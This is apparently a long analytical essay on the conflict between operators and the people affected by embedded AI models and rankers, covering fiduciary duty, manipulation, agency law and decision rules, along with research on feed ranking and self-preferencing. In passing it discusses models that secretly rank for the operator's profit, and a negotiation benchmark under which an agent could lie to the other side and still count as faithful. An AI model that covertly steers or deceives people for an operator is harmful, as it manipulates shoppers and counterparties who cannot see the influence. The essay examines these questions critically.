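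The argument gets stronger with scale. A shop assistant who quietly favours small suppliers affects one shop. A single model may rank goods for thousands of shops. If it favoured small suppliers in all of them, the company that trained it would in effect be setting trade policy without a vote or anyone being able to see it. The October 2026 Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, gives a related warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from operators.

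Paternalism, however, means overriding people's choices for their own good. A model that refused to bury a seller's lamp would be protecting someone else from the operator, which is usually much easier to justify than protecting the operator from itself. Obeying the operator doesn't keep the maker's morality out of the product either, because ranking operators above end users is itself a moral choice. So is OpenAI's rule that no operator can have people scored by protected traits. Concern about the maker's power is a good reason to keep such limits few and public, but it doesn't justify having none.

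### What competition can discipline

OpenAI also relies on competition to keep operators in check. In its October 2025 Model Spec, it expects operators who restrict people too much to be "less competitive in an open market". Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes almost the same words from an earlier version. If this is right, the model has less need to protect people from operators, because customers will do it by leaving.

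For competition to work in this way, several things have to happen in order:

1. The person notices that the result is worse than it could have been.
2. The person blames the operator, rather than bad luck or a shortage of good lamps.
3. A rival offers something better, and the person can tell.
4. The person can leave at a bearable cost.
5. Enough people leave to cost the operator more than the practice earns.

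OpenAI's sentence is about restrictions, and restrictions pass the first two steps almost automatically. If a shop's chat assistant refuses to discuss returns, customers notice at once and know whom to blame. But a model that puts the house brand first doesn't restrict shoppers, who can still scroll to every lamp on the site. The page looks the same as it would if the ranking were honest.

Whether the operator loses money on a practice can depend on how many customers notice it. Suppose the practice adds *g* dollars a year to the operator's ordinary profit of *m* dollars from each customer who stays, a share *n* of customers notice it, and a share *l* of those leave. The operator then loses money on the practice only if *n* × *l* is greater than *g* / (*g* + *m*). If the practice adds $2 to an ordinary profit of $38, more than one customer in twenty has to leave. That could easily happen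 when every customer notices, as with the chat assistant. But if only three in a hundred notice, the practice makes money even if all three leave.

Defenders of the market argument can reply that these shares aren't fixed. A journalist or a competitor might expose the practice, and then almost everyone would know, so an operator that cares about its reputation should consider that risk even while nobody is complaining. This probably does restrain large, well-known companies. But somebody has to discover the practice first, which is hard when outsiders see only a list of lamps.

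Rivals may also have little reason to expose each other. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, shows that costs some buyers overlook can stay hidden even when firms compete hard. One of its examples is a cheap printer that needs expensive ink. A rival could advertise the true cost of the ink, but buyers who understand it may keep buying the cheap printer and print less. The rival would then have paid to educate people who don't switch. Similarly, a shopper who learns that the house brand always comes first may stay for the low delivery charges and scroll past the top few results.

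The market argument works best for the person writing an email. Suggestions appear on the screen, so the writer can judge them, switch them off or change programs. The customer at the help desk notices a long wait but can't tell whether the model, a staff shortage or a busy week caused it, and changing companies may mean moving years of records. The recipient of the email isn't a customer of the email program, so they have no business to withdraw from it.

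Sellers can usually tell when their sales have fallen, and they have a strong motive to find out why. But leaving is hard, because a seller who quits the marketplace also loses access to its shoppers. In *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006), the economist Mark Armstrong analysed markets where one group uses a single platform and the other joins several. The platforms compete hard for the first group, but each has a monopoly over access to the members it wins. If most shoppers stick to one site while sellers list on all of them, competition will mostly benefit shoppers, and a site can treat sellers badly without losing many.

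The companies that make the models also compete, and their competition favours operators. Operators choose and pay for a model, so a maker whose model often overruled them would lose business to one whose model didn't. Shoppers, sellers and people with support tickets have no part in that choice. Because of this commercial pressure, a model's deference to operators is weak evidence that anyone has weighed the other interests, though the pressure doesn't show that deferring is wrong.

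### Loyalty and fiduciary duty

The common law places a fiduciary duty on agents, which means that people who act on someone else's behalf must put that person's interests first. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites a description of this duty as a shift from "self-serving to other-serving". Applied directly to a model embedded in a product, the duty favors the operator, because agents owe loyalty to the person they act for and the operator gives the model its instructions.

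People who want companies to be loyal to the public start from the relationship between a company and those who depend on it. In 2016, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating digital services as "information fiduciaries" towards their users. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who have argued for a duty of loyalty in privacy law, write that loyalty, "like much else in the law, is about power", in a passage Kolt quotes. If power were enough to create a duty of loyalty, the marketplace would owe one to both the shopper and the seller, since it has plenty of power over both.

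Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a fiduciary duty requires an undertaking as well as power. One party must have promised or implied that it will act in the other's interest, and the other must reasonably rely on this. An employer controls things that matter a great deal to an employee, who often can't do much about it, but is not the employee's fiduciary. Lange argues that the makers of AI assistants give such an undertaking through design. An assistant that acts attentive and concerned for months invites the user to depend on it, regardless of the terms of service. The user can't inspect the training or the updates, and leaving gives little protection against choices made for reasons unrelated to the user's welfare.

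Once the relationship exists, the company owes four duties. It must put the user's interests ahead of its own (loyalty), find out enough to make competent decisions (care), use its powers for purposes that fit the relationship (good faith) and tell the user what they need to know to protect themselves (candour). If two companies share control over how the system behaves, they share the duties, which matters for embedded models because one company trains the model and another writes the system prompt.

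In Lange's example, a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she personally profits from breaches her duty of loyalty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to judgment uncompromised by her own interests. By this standard, a marketplace that ranked lamps by its own profit margin would wrong its shoppers even when the house-brand lamp was the best. A fiduciary with such a conflict must remove it or keep it from influencing decisions, and must stop the activity if neither is possible.

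Lange applies the theory to assistants that people use over long periods and expressly leaves out digital platforms in general, which would seem to exclude people who have never heard of the model. Their ignorance may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because a trustee owes duties even to beneficiaries who don't know that the trust exists, including children not yet born. Lange separates relationships like trusteeship, where the duties begin when someone takes on the role, from those that become fiduciary because of how they develop. The other person's reliance has to be shown only in the second kind, and even there the person can rely on the operator without knowing how the operator does its work.

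A shopper who has used the same site for years and trusts the heading "best match" relies on the marketplace, and the heading arguably implies that the marketplace has tried to find one. It makes no difference whether a model or a clerk sorts the results. The help desk's customer has a similar but weaker claim, based on one form and an automatic reply saying that someone will look into the fault.

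Sellers and email recipients have a much weaker claim to loyalty. The maker of the email program has promised the recipient nothing. The marketplace has a contract with each seller, but it can't put each of several hundred rival sellers first. Both groups fall outside the theory because nobody has undertaken to act for them, and telling them about the model wouldn't change this. A legislature could create a duty towards everyone whom a company ranks or sorts, but it would have to be a duty of fairness or care, because the company can't be loyal to all of them at once. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

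Responding to Balkin in 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to making companies fiduciaries at all. They argued that some companies make money in ways that inherently conflict with their users' interests. They also doubted that anyone could enforce such duties at scale, and worried that the label would replace stronger measures. Lange's narrower theory avoids some of these objections by covering fewer relationships, but that also makes it less useful for marketplaces and help desks.

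Lange acknowledges another drawback of the duty of care, which is that a company can only detect harm that users can't see by watching those users more closely. To learn how often its model sends victims of account theft to the forgotten-password queue, a help desk would have to track what happened to those customers afterwards, and some of them would not welcome that.

### Hidden influence and the publicity test

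In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum make a case for the affected person that doesn't depend on any relationship. They define manipulation as a hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits the person's weaknesses, where "hidden" means that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Unlike coercion, which removes options, manipulation interferes with how the person chooses between them. The wrong is the person's loss of control over their own decision, so a manipulated shopper has a complaint even if the product turns out to be fine.

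A person's ignorance made reliance harder to show, but on this account it makes the case stronger. The unlabelled house brand fits the definition quite well because the operator intends the effect, the shopper can't easily discover it, and it works through the shopper's habit of treating the top result as the best.

A sceptic would say that shops have always done this. Supermarkets put profitable products at eye level and bread at the back, and few customers think about why. If every influence that people fail to notice counts as manipulation, so does most of retail design. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can answer that manipulation must also exploit a weakness. Whether that answer works here depends on whether trusting the first result is a weakness or a sensible way to save time, and it may be both. The habit is sensible only because search results are usually ranked honestly, and an operator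 who uses it to sell a worse lamp is taking advantage of that honesty.

The theory also does little to help people who may have been treated unfairly but weren't manipulated, because the model didn't influence their decisions. The customer with the stolen account makes no decision while the ticket sits in the wrong queue, and the seller loses a sale because the ranking influenced someone else.

A simple way to test hidden influence is to imagine announcing it. Immanuel Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adapted the idea in *Nudge* (2008), arguing that a government should not steer people's choices in ways it could not or would not publicly defend to them.

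The house-brand instruction only partly passes the test. "We show our own lamps first" would probably pass, since plenty of shops openly promote their own products, but adding "and would rather you thought they were the best match" would make it fail. The problem is therefore the secrecy more than the order, and a small label might be enough to fix it.

Some good practices seem to fail the test. If a help desk published the phrases that move a ticket up the queue, every customer would soon use them. The usual answer is to announce the policy and keep the details private. The help desk could tell customers, "We give priority to messages that suggest a stolen account, and we don't say how we spot them," without making them feel cheated.

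Wrong actions can also pass the publicity test, and this problem is harder to fix. Kant acknowledged it, noting that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. A software company whose customers can't realistically move their data elsewhere could announce that it answers their tickets last, and they would stay. The publicity test and the market argument therefore both work badly for people who can't leave.

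### Duties to outsiders

People who work for one side often still have duties to the other. A lawyer represents the client but may not lie to the client's opponent. This suggests a middle position in which the model serves the operator within limits that protect everyone else.

Agency law is the most developed version. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that this area of law covers the principal, the agent and the third party, meaning the outsider who deals with the agent. The agent owes loyalty to the principal, but the third party also gets a few more modest protections, which Riedl and Desai describe in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). If an agent doesn't reveal that someone else is behind a deal, the third party can treat the agent as the principal. An agent who claims to act for someone also guarantees having the authority to do so. A principal can't keep the profitable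 deals and disown the bad ones, because then nobody would risk dealing with agents. An agent who commits a wrong such as fraud is personally liable, even if the principal ordered it.

These rules suit people who bargain with an agent, but most people affected by an embedded model aren't bargaining with anyone. The shopper knows whose shop it is but doesn't know that an agent is at work. Under agency law, once the third party knows the principal, "the agent vanishes", as Riedl and Desai put it, and the dealings are between the third party and the principal. The marketplace is therefore responsible for a ranking it ordered and can't blame the model.

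An agent's duties to outsiders are fairly limited, though. A buyer's agent must not lie to the seller but has no duty to get the seller a good price. Designers of AI agents might leave out even the ban on lying. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that negotiate on someone's behalf, turns five duties from agency law (loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence) into events that a program can check. To count as a "faithful success", the agent must reach the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The benchmark describes candour as making no false factual claims on the principal's behalf, but it reports candour separately and measures it by whether the agent misreports an offer to its own principal. An agent could apparently get a good price by lying to the other side and still count as faithful.

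Professional codes are often more demanding. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person, and allow them to break a client's confidence to prevent a reasonably certain death. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers puts public safety, health and welfare first. If someone overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the client and any other appropriate authority. An embedded model that followed this code would make sure somebody read the message about a heater that smells of gas, whatever labels the operator had allowed.

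The prohibitions in these codes transfer to a model more easily than the duties to report. Not lying and not helping with a fraud require much less knowledge of the situation than reporting does. An engineer who raises an alarm has usually visited the site, can ask questions and could lose their licence if the alarm is reckless. A sorting model has a few hundred words of text and may be processing last year's tickets. If a million such models reported suspected wrongdoing, they would produce a lot of false alarms, and it isn't clear who would be accountable for them.

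Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling treat alignment (making an AI system's behaviour fit the right aims) as a relationship between the system, its user, its developer and society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) lists ways this relationship can go wrong. A system may favour the developer at the user's expense, for example by manipulating the user for the developer's ends, or the user at society's expense, by helping one person dominate others. It can also favour society at the user's expense, or the user at the developer's expense. Operators can therefore be wronged too, for instance by a model that gives away a shop's stock to anyone who asks.

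The list is useful because it includes people who give the model no instructions, but it needs some adjustment for embedded models. "Developer" covers both the company that trained the model and the company that built the product, which may want different things. "Society" has to cover the seller, the rival seller who moved up a place and the person who received the email. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cautions that society isn't a single thing with a single interest.

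The list also doesn't specify when one party gains "at the expense of" another. A shopper who buys the house-brand lamp is worse off than with an honest ranking, but may be better off than with no search function.

### Three decision rules

The positions are easier to compare as rules for choosing between outputs. Let *a* be an output the model could give, such as a list of lamps or a label for a ticket. Let V(a) be what the operator gains from it and U(a) what the affected person gains.

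- The operator-only rule is to choose the *a* that maximises V(a).
- The weighted rule is to choose the *a* that maximises V(a) + wU(a), where *w* is a number, zero or more, that sets how much the person's interests count.
- The floor rule is to choose the *a* that maximises V(a) among those where U(a) is at least B, a baseline below which the person must not fall.

The operator-only rule is the case for deference in its pure form. Operators may still treat people well under it, because an operator who fears losing customers has a reason to please them, and V already includes that reason. This is the market argument again, and it fails where customers can't notice bad treatment or leave. OpenAI's chain of command is close to this rule but adds some fixed prohibitions.

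The weighted rule lets a model trade the operator's gain against the affected person's loss. When *w* is zero, it matches the operator-only rule, and as *w* grows, it comes closer to serving the affected person alone. The rule accounts for how much is at stake, which seems right, because a model should be more willing to cost the operator a dollar if this saves a customer a thousand. But somebody has to choose *w* and compare a shop's profit with a stranger's lost afternoon. The rule also allows serious harm to a person if the operator gains enough from it. If the model adds up gains across many people, it might accept a disaster for one customer so that ten thousand others each wait a few seconds less.

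The floor rule prevents that. The floor is what philosophers call a side constraint, a limit on what may be done to a person however much others would gain. Robert Nozick made the term familiar in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The rule fits the idea behind agency law and professional codes, that an agent works for one side but must meet a minimum standard in how it treats the other. Above the floor, though, the rule gives the person's interests no weight. If two rankings earn the marketplace $1.00 and $1.01 and the less profitable one is far better for the shopper, the rule still picks the more profitable one as long as both clear the baseline. Combining the rule with a small positive *w* would fix this.

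None of the rules fully captures loyalty as Lange describes it. Under the rules, whether an output is acceptable depends on what each side gets, but the self-dealing trustee does wrong even when her investment succeeds. A company that accepted a duty of loyalty would have to change who makes decisions and what those people are paid for, as well as which outputs the model may choose.

### Choosing the baseline

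Most of the disagreement about the floor rule is really about B. At least three baselines have something to be said for them.

The no-model baseline is what the person would have had if the product contained no model. It fits the common view that nobody can complain about a service that leaves them better off. But this baseline is often very low. An unordered list of several hundred lamps, for example, is nearly useless, so almost any ranking improves on it. The baseline is also hard to determine, because without a model the help desk might have a clerk who reads every message carefully, or it might have closed. The comparison becomes more artificial as companies stop maintaining their older methods.

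The honest-model baseline is what the person would get if the same model did the job the product appears to do, without regard to the operator's private interests. It captures the shopper's complaint better, since the shopper expected the best match and could have had it. However, this baseline depends on what the product appears to offer. A list headed "featured" appears to offer less than one headed "best match", so an operator can lower the baseline by changing the heading.

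The floor rule may also leave the operator with no choice. In a strict ranking, moving any lamp above its place in the honest order pushes at least one other lamp down, so if every seller is entitled to at least their honest place, the rule allows only the honest order. The same is true of a queue of support tickets. The rule is too strict for most shops, which have always chosen what to put in the window. It could protect sellers only against large drops, but someone would then have to decide what counts as large.

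The acceptance baseline is the worst treatment the person would accept if the operator told them about it. It turns the publicity test into a threshold. It lets a shop promote its own brand, for example, as long as informed shoppers would put up with it. The baseline resembles a view that Lange attributes to Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, that fiduciary duties are the terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained.

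Imagined agreement is awkward to rely on because nobody has actually agreed, and what people would accept depends on their alternatives. A seller who gets 90% of their sales from one marketplace would accept almost any treatment rather than leave, so this baseline gives the least protection to the people who need it most. A baseline of what people would accept if they had a decent alternative is more plausible, but it replaces a prediction about real people with a judgment about what counts as decent.

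Changing the baseline can reverse the answer even when the rule, the operator's gain and the person's gain stay the same. The table shows how the floor rule applies to three instructions and covers only the person named in each.

| Instruction | No-model baseline | Honest-model baseline | Acceptance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the house brand first without a label (shopper) | Allowed if the list still beats an unsorted one | Forbidden under the heading "best match" if a better lamp drops down | Probably allowed if the lamps are decent and cheap |
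| Answer customers with large contracts first (small customer) | Allowed if automation has shortened everyone's wait | Depends on what the company says about its queue | Probably allowed if waits stay reasonable |
| Send customers who are unlikely to leave to the slowest queue (one such customer) | Allowed if even that queue is faster than before | Forbidden if the form promises help according to need | Forbidden if the customer has a decent alternative |

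Two people who disagree about whether the house brand may come first could agree about the facts, and even about the floor rule, and differ only over which column to read. The instruction about customers who are unlikely to leave easily passes the no-model baseline if the new system is fast enough, yet most people would find it objectionable because the operator is using what it knows about the customers against them. That counts against using the no-model baseline alone.

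When several people are affected, each needs a separate floor, and there may be no output that meets every floor. If two customers have both been promised the next available engineer, one of them will get less than promised. The floor rule doesn't determine which one, so the operator needs some other way to distribute the loss, such as first helping the person who would suffer most from waiting.

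A model that scores one lamp at a time can't calculate any of these baselines, because it isn't given the heading, the other lamps or the shopper's alternatives. The operator can see most of this and could measure, for example, how much more shoppers pay when the house brand comes first. The company that makes the model has to write rules for products it has never seen, so in practice it replaces the floor with prohibitions that a model can check against the text it is given, such as a ban on lowering a lamp's score because of the seller's name.

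## Ranking and recommendation

Software sorts a list by number, so an operator that wants to rank lamps, posts or job adverts has to turn its priorities into a score. Much of the conflict between operators and the people their rankings affect is about what goes into that score and how much each part counts.

### How a ranker works

X (2026) publishes a description of the system behind its "For You" feed, along with the core of the code, which it first released in its present form in January 2026, according to PPC Land. When someone opens the feed, the system collects recent posts from the accounts they follow and adds posts from the rest of the site that resemble what they have engaged with before. It drops duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts they have blocked. For each remaining post, a model predicts how likely this user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post,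 replying, lingering on it, muting its author or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

It then lowers the scores of posts by authors who already appear in the list, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and puts the highest-scoring posts first.

The weights can matter more than the predictions. In April 2023, Twitter, now X, published weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. Counting only those three actions, a holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.135 − 0.037, or about 0.15. An insulting post with a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report scores about 0.49, so it ranks above the photo. If a reply had the same weight as a like, the photo would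 rank higher, even though the model's predictions about the user would be the same.

So the operator's interest enters mainly through the weights, which the company chooses. X explains that likes and reposts count for a post and that blocks and reports count against it, but its description doesn't give the current weights. The choice of actions matters too, since none of the 15 records whether a user was glad, an hour later, to have read the post. An operator can also act outside the formula, for example by placing ads in the feed. PPC Land reported that Elon Musk had promised to publish the code that selects ads as well as ordinary posts, and an update in May 2026 added an ad-placement module.

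Like the model that scores lamps one at a time, X's model scores each post without information about the other candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on which others are in the batch.

X took the design of this model from Grok-1, a language model that its sister company xAI had released openly. But the ranker learns from records of what users did, and nobody instructs it in words. Rules like OpenAI's and Anthropic's would mostly not apply here, because a model that outputs the probability of a reply has no system prompt to interpret and no request to refuse. The operator sets its priorities through the list of weights, which ordinary code applies to the model's predictions.

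Other companies have gone further towards ranking with language models. *360Brew*, by Hamed Firooz and colleagues (2025), describes a LinkedIn model with 150 billion parameters that reads a member's profile and history as text and predicts from a written prompt how the member will respond to a post or job posting. It covered more than 30 prediction tasks and did at least as well as LinkedIn's existing systems in offline tests. *PLUM*, by Ruining He and colleagues (2025), describes how YouTube adapted a pretrained language model to select candidate videos for ranking by generating short codes that stand for them. Meta announced in November 2025 that GEM, an advertising model built on similar principles to large language models, had raised the number of purchases and other actions that follow an ad by about 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed.

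If the ranker takes a written prompt, an operator could add a preference in one sentence, such as "favour our own brand". That would be easier than retraining a model, but an auditor could find the sentence.

### Two lamps

Suppose the marketplace has two offers for "desk lamp" at the same price. Offer A has a match quality of 0.9 out of 1 and earns the marketplace £2 when it sells. Offer B has a quality of 0.7 and earns £6. The marketplace scores them with

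score = quality + λ × margin

where λ (lambda) is a number it chooses. A scores 0.9 + 2λ and B scores 0.7 + 6λ, so B overtakes A once λ exceeds 0.05.

If a lamp of full quality is worth £30 to the buyer, A is worth £27 and B is worth £21. A buyer who buys the top-ranked lamp therefore loses £6 when B replaces A at the top, while the marketplace gains £4.

Under the operator-only rule, B wins, since £6 is more than £2. Under the weighted rule, A is worth 2 + 27*w* and B is worth 6 + 21*w*, so A wins if *w*, the weight on the buyer's interests, is above two thirds. Choosing λ also sets *w*. For these figures, *w* = 1 / (30λ), so a marketplace that sets λ at 0.1 has set *w* at one third and treats £1 of the buyer's money as worth about 33p of its own. This can happen without anyone there discussing it, for example when an engineer raises λ until profits stop growing.

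The floor rule again depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an honest ranking, the buyer is entitled to £27 and only A meets the floor. If it is an unsorted list, and that list would lead the typical buyer to a lamp worth £15, both offers clear the floor and the rule picks B. Under the acceptance baseline, a £2 difference in the estimate of how much the buyer would give up for the site's convenience can change the result. A buyer who would accept losing £5 has a floor of £22, which B misses, but one who would accept losing £7 has a floor of £20, which B meets.

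The seller of A also has a stake. Suppose each sale earns that seller £5. If B belongs to another independent seller who would earn the same, one seller's gain cancels the other's loss and the threshold for *w* stays at two thirds. But if B is the marketplace's own lamp, its £6 margin already includes whatever a seller would have made. Switching from A to B then costs the buyer and A's seller £11 between them, and A is the better choice once *w* is above 4/11, or about 0.36. By this rule, a marketplace needs a stronger justification for promoting its own brand than for an ordinary promotion, even when the shopper loses the same amount.

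Over a thousand sales, no buyer loses more than £6, but the seller of A loses £5,000. A floor low enough to allow each buyer's loss could still rule out the seller's. One compromise is to put B first in only one search out of five. The seller then loses £1,000, the average buyer loses £1.20, and the marketplace gains £800 instead of £4,000.

This takes the 0.9 and the 0.7 as given, but in practice they are predictions, usually based on past clicks and sales. A lamp that has spent a year on page nine has few of either. Its low rank may be part of the reason for its low estimated quality, and the seller has no way to tell how large a part.

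### Evidence of self-preferencing

Operators sometimes rank their own products above others, a practice called self-preferencing. In 2017 the European Commission found that Google had placed its own shopping comparison service prominently in search results while its algorithms demoted rival services. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on page four. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the decision in 2024.

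According to the Commission's figures, the ten results on Google's first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on page two received about 1%. Some of that gap exists because better results come first, but position also affects clicks. Moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half, even though its relevance hadn't changed.

Outsiders have to infer whether a marketplace favors its own products. Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record what a panel of shoppers saw when they searched. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than products with similar observable features, and the boost was 30% to 60% of the prominence that Amazon gave to sponsored products. Amazon also has return rates and delivery records that the study could not observe, so some of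 the boost could reflect product quality rather than profit margins. Sellers can't settle the question, but Amazon could with its own data.

### What engagement measures

A social network earns money from attention, so it has no profit margin on each post to add to the ranking. Its operator's interest enters earlier, when the network uses engagement as a proxy for what people want.

Facebook's history shows that the weights in a ranking system can affect what people post. In 2018 the company redesigned its feed to promote what it called meaningful social interactions. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, reported from internal documents that a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had adapted to the change.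 One Polish party's team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative.

Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus (2021), in *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"*, describe how Facebook weighted the angry-face emoji when ranking posts. Facebook had counted it as five likes since 2017, and its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew many angry faces were more likely to contain misinformation and abuse. In September 2020 the company cut the weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site didn't change, so Facebook apparently hadn't needed the extra weight to keep them active.

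People choose whether to reply, so engagement might still be a fair guide to what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

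Overall, participants preferred the ranked tweets by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a very small effect. But they rated the political tweets chosen by the algorithm 0.18 SD lower than those from the chronological feed. The ranked feed contained more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and reading it left people feeling worse about that side (−0.17 SD). But it also made them a little happier.

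Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking of political tweets therefore served the operator and the user's habits rather than the user's stated wishes. Those stated wishes may not be the real ones, since people may tell a survey that they want calm political news because it sounds better. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the audit covers only one point in time.

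### Experiments on political attitudes

The largest experiments found that changing the order of posts had no detectable effect on people's politics. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports a study, conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election, of more than 23,000 Facebook users and more than 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, a random group saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of Meta's ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. But the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

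Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts and the other reduced the proportion of posts from like-minded sources, and neither detectably changed people's political opinions. The samples were big enough that large short-term effects would probably have been detected.

Critics have questioned how far the result extends. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit unreliable news, so the experiment used a version of the algorithm that restricted such news more than usual. Milli and colleagues note that an experiment that changes the feed for some users can't measure how ranking changes what everybody else posts. The Polish party's move to negative posts is one such effect, and people in both arms of an experiment would have seen its posts.

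A third objection is that switching an algorithm off may not undo what it did while it was on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching it on and of switching it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the company's involvement, and 4,965 people completed the study.

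Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, X's default. Moving them to the chronological feed had no significant effect on their political views, which matches the Meta result. Among the 24% who had started on the chronological feed, turning on the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 SD and shifted views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For instance, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

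In the experiment, the ranking had no measurable effect on which party people identified with, how warmly they felt towards each party, or their wellbeing, whichever way they switched.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes partly from the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and would still see their posts after returning to a chronological feed. This is plausible, but the people who had chosen the chronological feed might simply react differently. The positive findings also come from about 1,200 people, a much smaller group than the one that produced the null results, and from one platform under one owner.

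In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change what consenting users saw in their X feeds, instead of switching the ranking off. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and a post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

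The 1,256 people who finished the study rated their warmth toward the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100. Fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 points, and more hostile posts lowered it by 2.5. Anger and sadness moved in the expected direction while people were scrolling, but the survey afterwards found no lasting difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift in warmth to about three years of change in US public opinion, but the confidence interval for the 2.1-point increase runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. Nobody knows how long it would last.

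The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a chronological feed removes hostile posts only incidentally, whereas the extension removed nearly all of them. Together, they suggest that feed ranking can shift opinions a little under some conditions, but they don't support the idea that it routinely transforms them. Small effects are a problem for the floor rule because they would count only under the weighted rule. A two-point drop in warmth leaves no individual below any reasonable baseline, but across a hundred million users it might matter a great deal, including to supporters of the other party, whether or not they use X.

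### Who knows that a ranker is there

In the early years of feed ranking, many users did not know it was happening. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015) and found that 25 did not know Facebook filtered their feed. Some had noticed that certain friends no longer appeared and concluded that those friends had hidden posts from them or drifted away. When the researchers showed participants everything Facebook had left out, many were surprised or angry at first, but most became as satisfied with Facebook as before.

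Forty people can't represent Facebook's users, but their mistake is instructive because it harmed a third person. They blamed the friend whose posts disappeared for what was a ranking decision. That friend was in much the same position as the seller on page nine.

Awareness has probably risen since then, though larger surveys still found big gaps. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of US Facebook users said they understood "not very well" or "not at all well" why certain posts appeared in their feed. In Norway, *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (Anne-Britt Gran, Peter Booth and Taina Bucher, 2020) found that 61% of people reported little or no awareness of algorithms.

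Knowing that a ranker exists doesn't help people recognise what it is doing. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues had installed the extension themselves and agreed to a study of their feed, but 74% reported noticing no impact on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. This weakens the argument that competition will discipline operators.

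### The trials over young users

In the United States, people who believe that social networks harmed them as children have sued the companies. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, half in compensation and half in punitive damages (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta has appealed.

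A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), that case was about child predators and misleading claims that the platforms were safe, so it has little to do with ranking.

Most of the later cases ended without a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). By 30 October, Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant.

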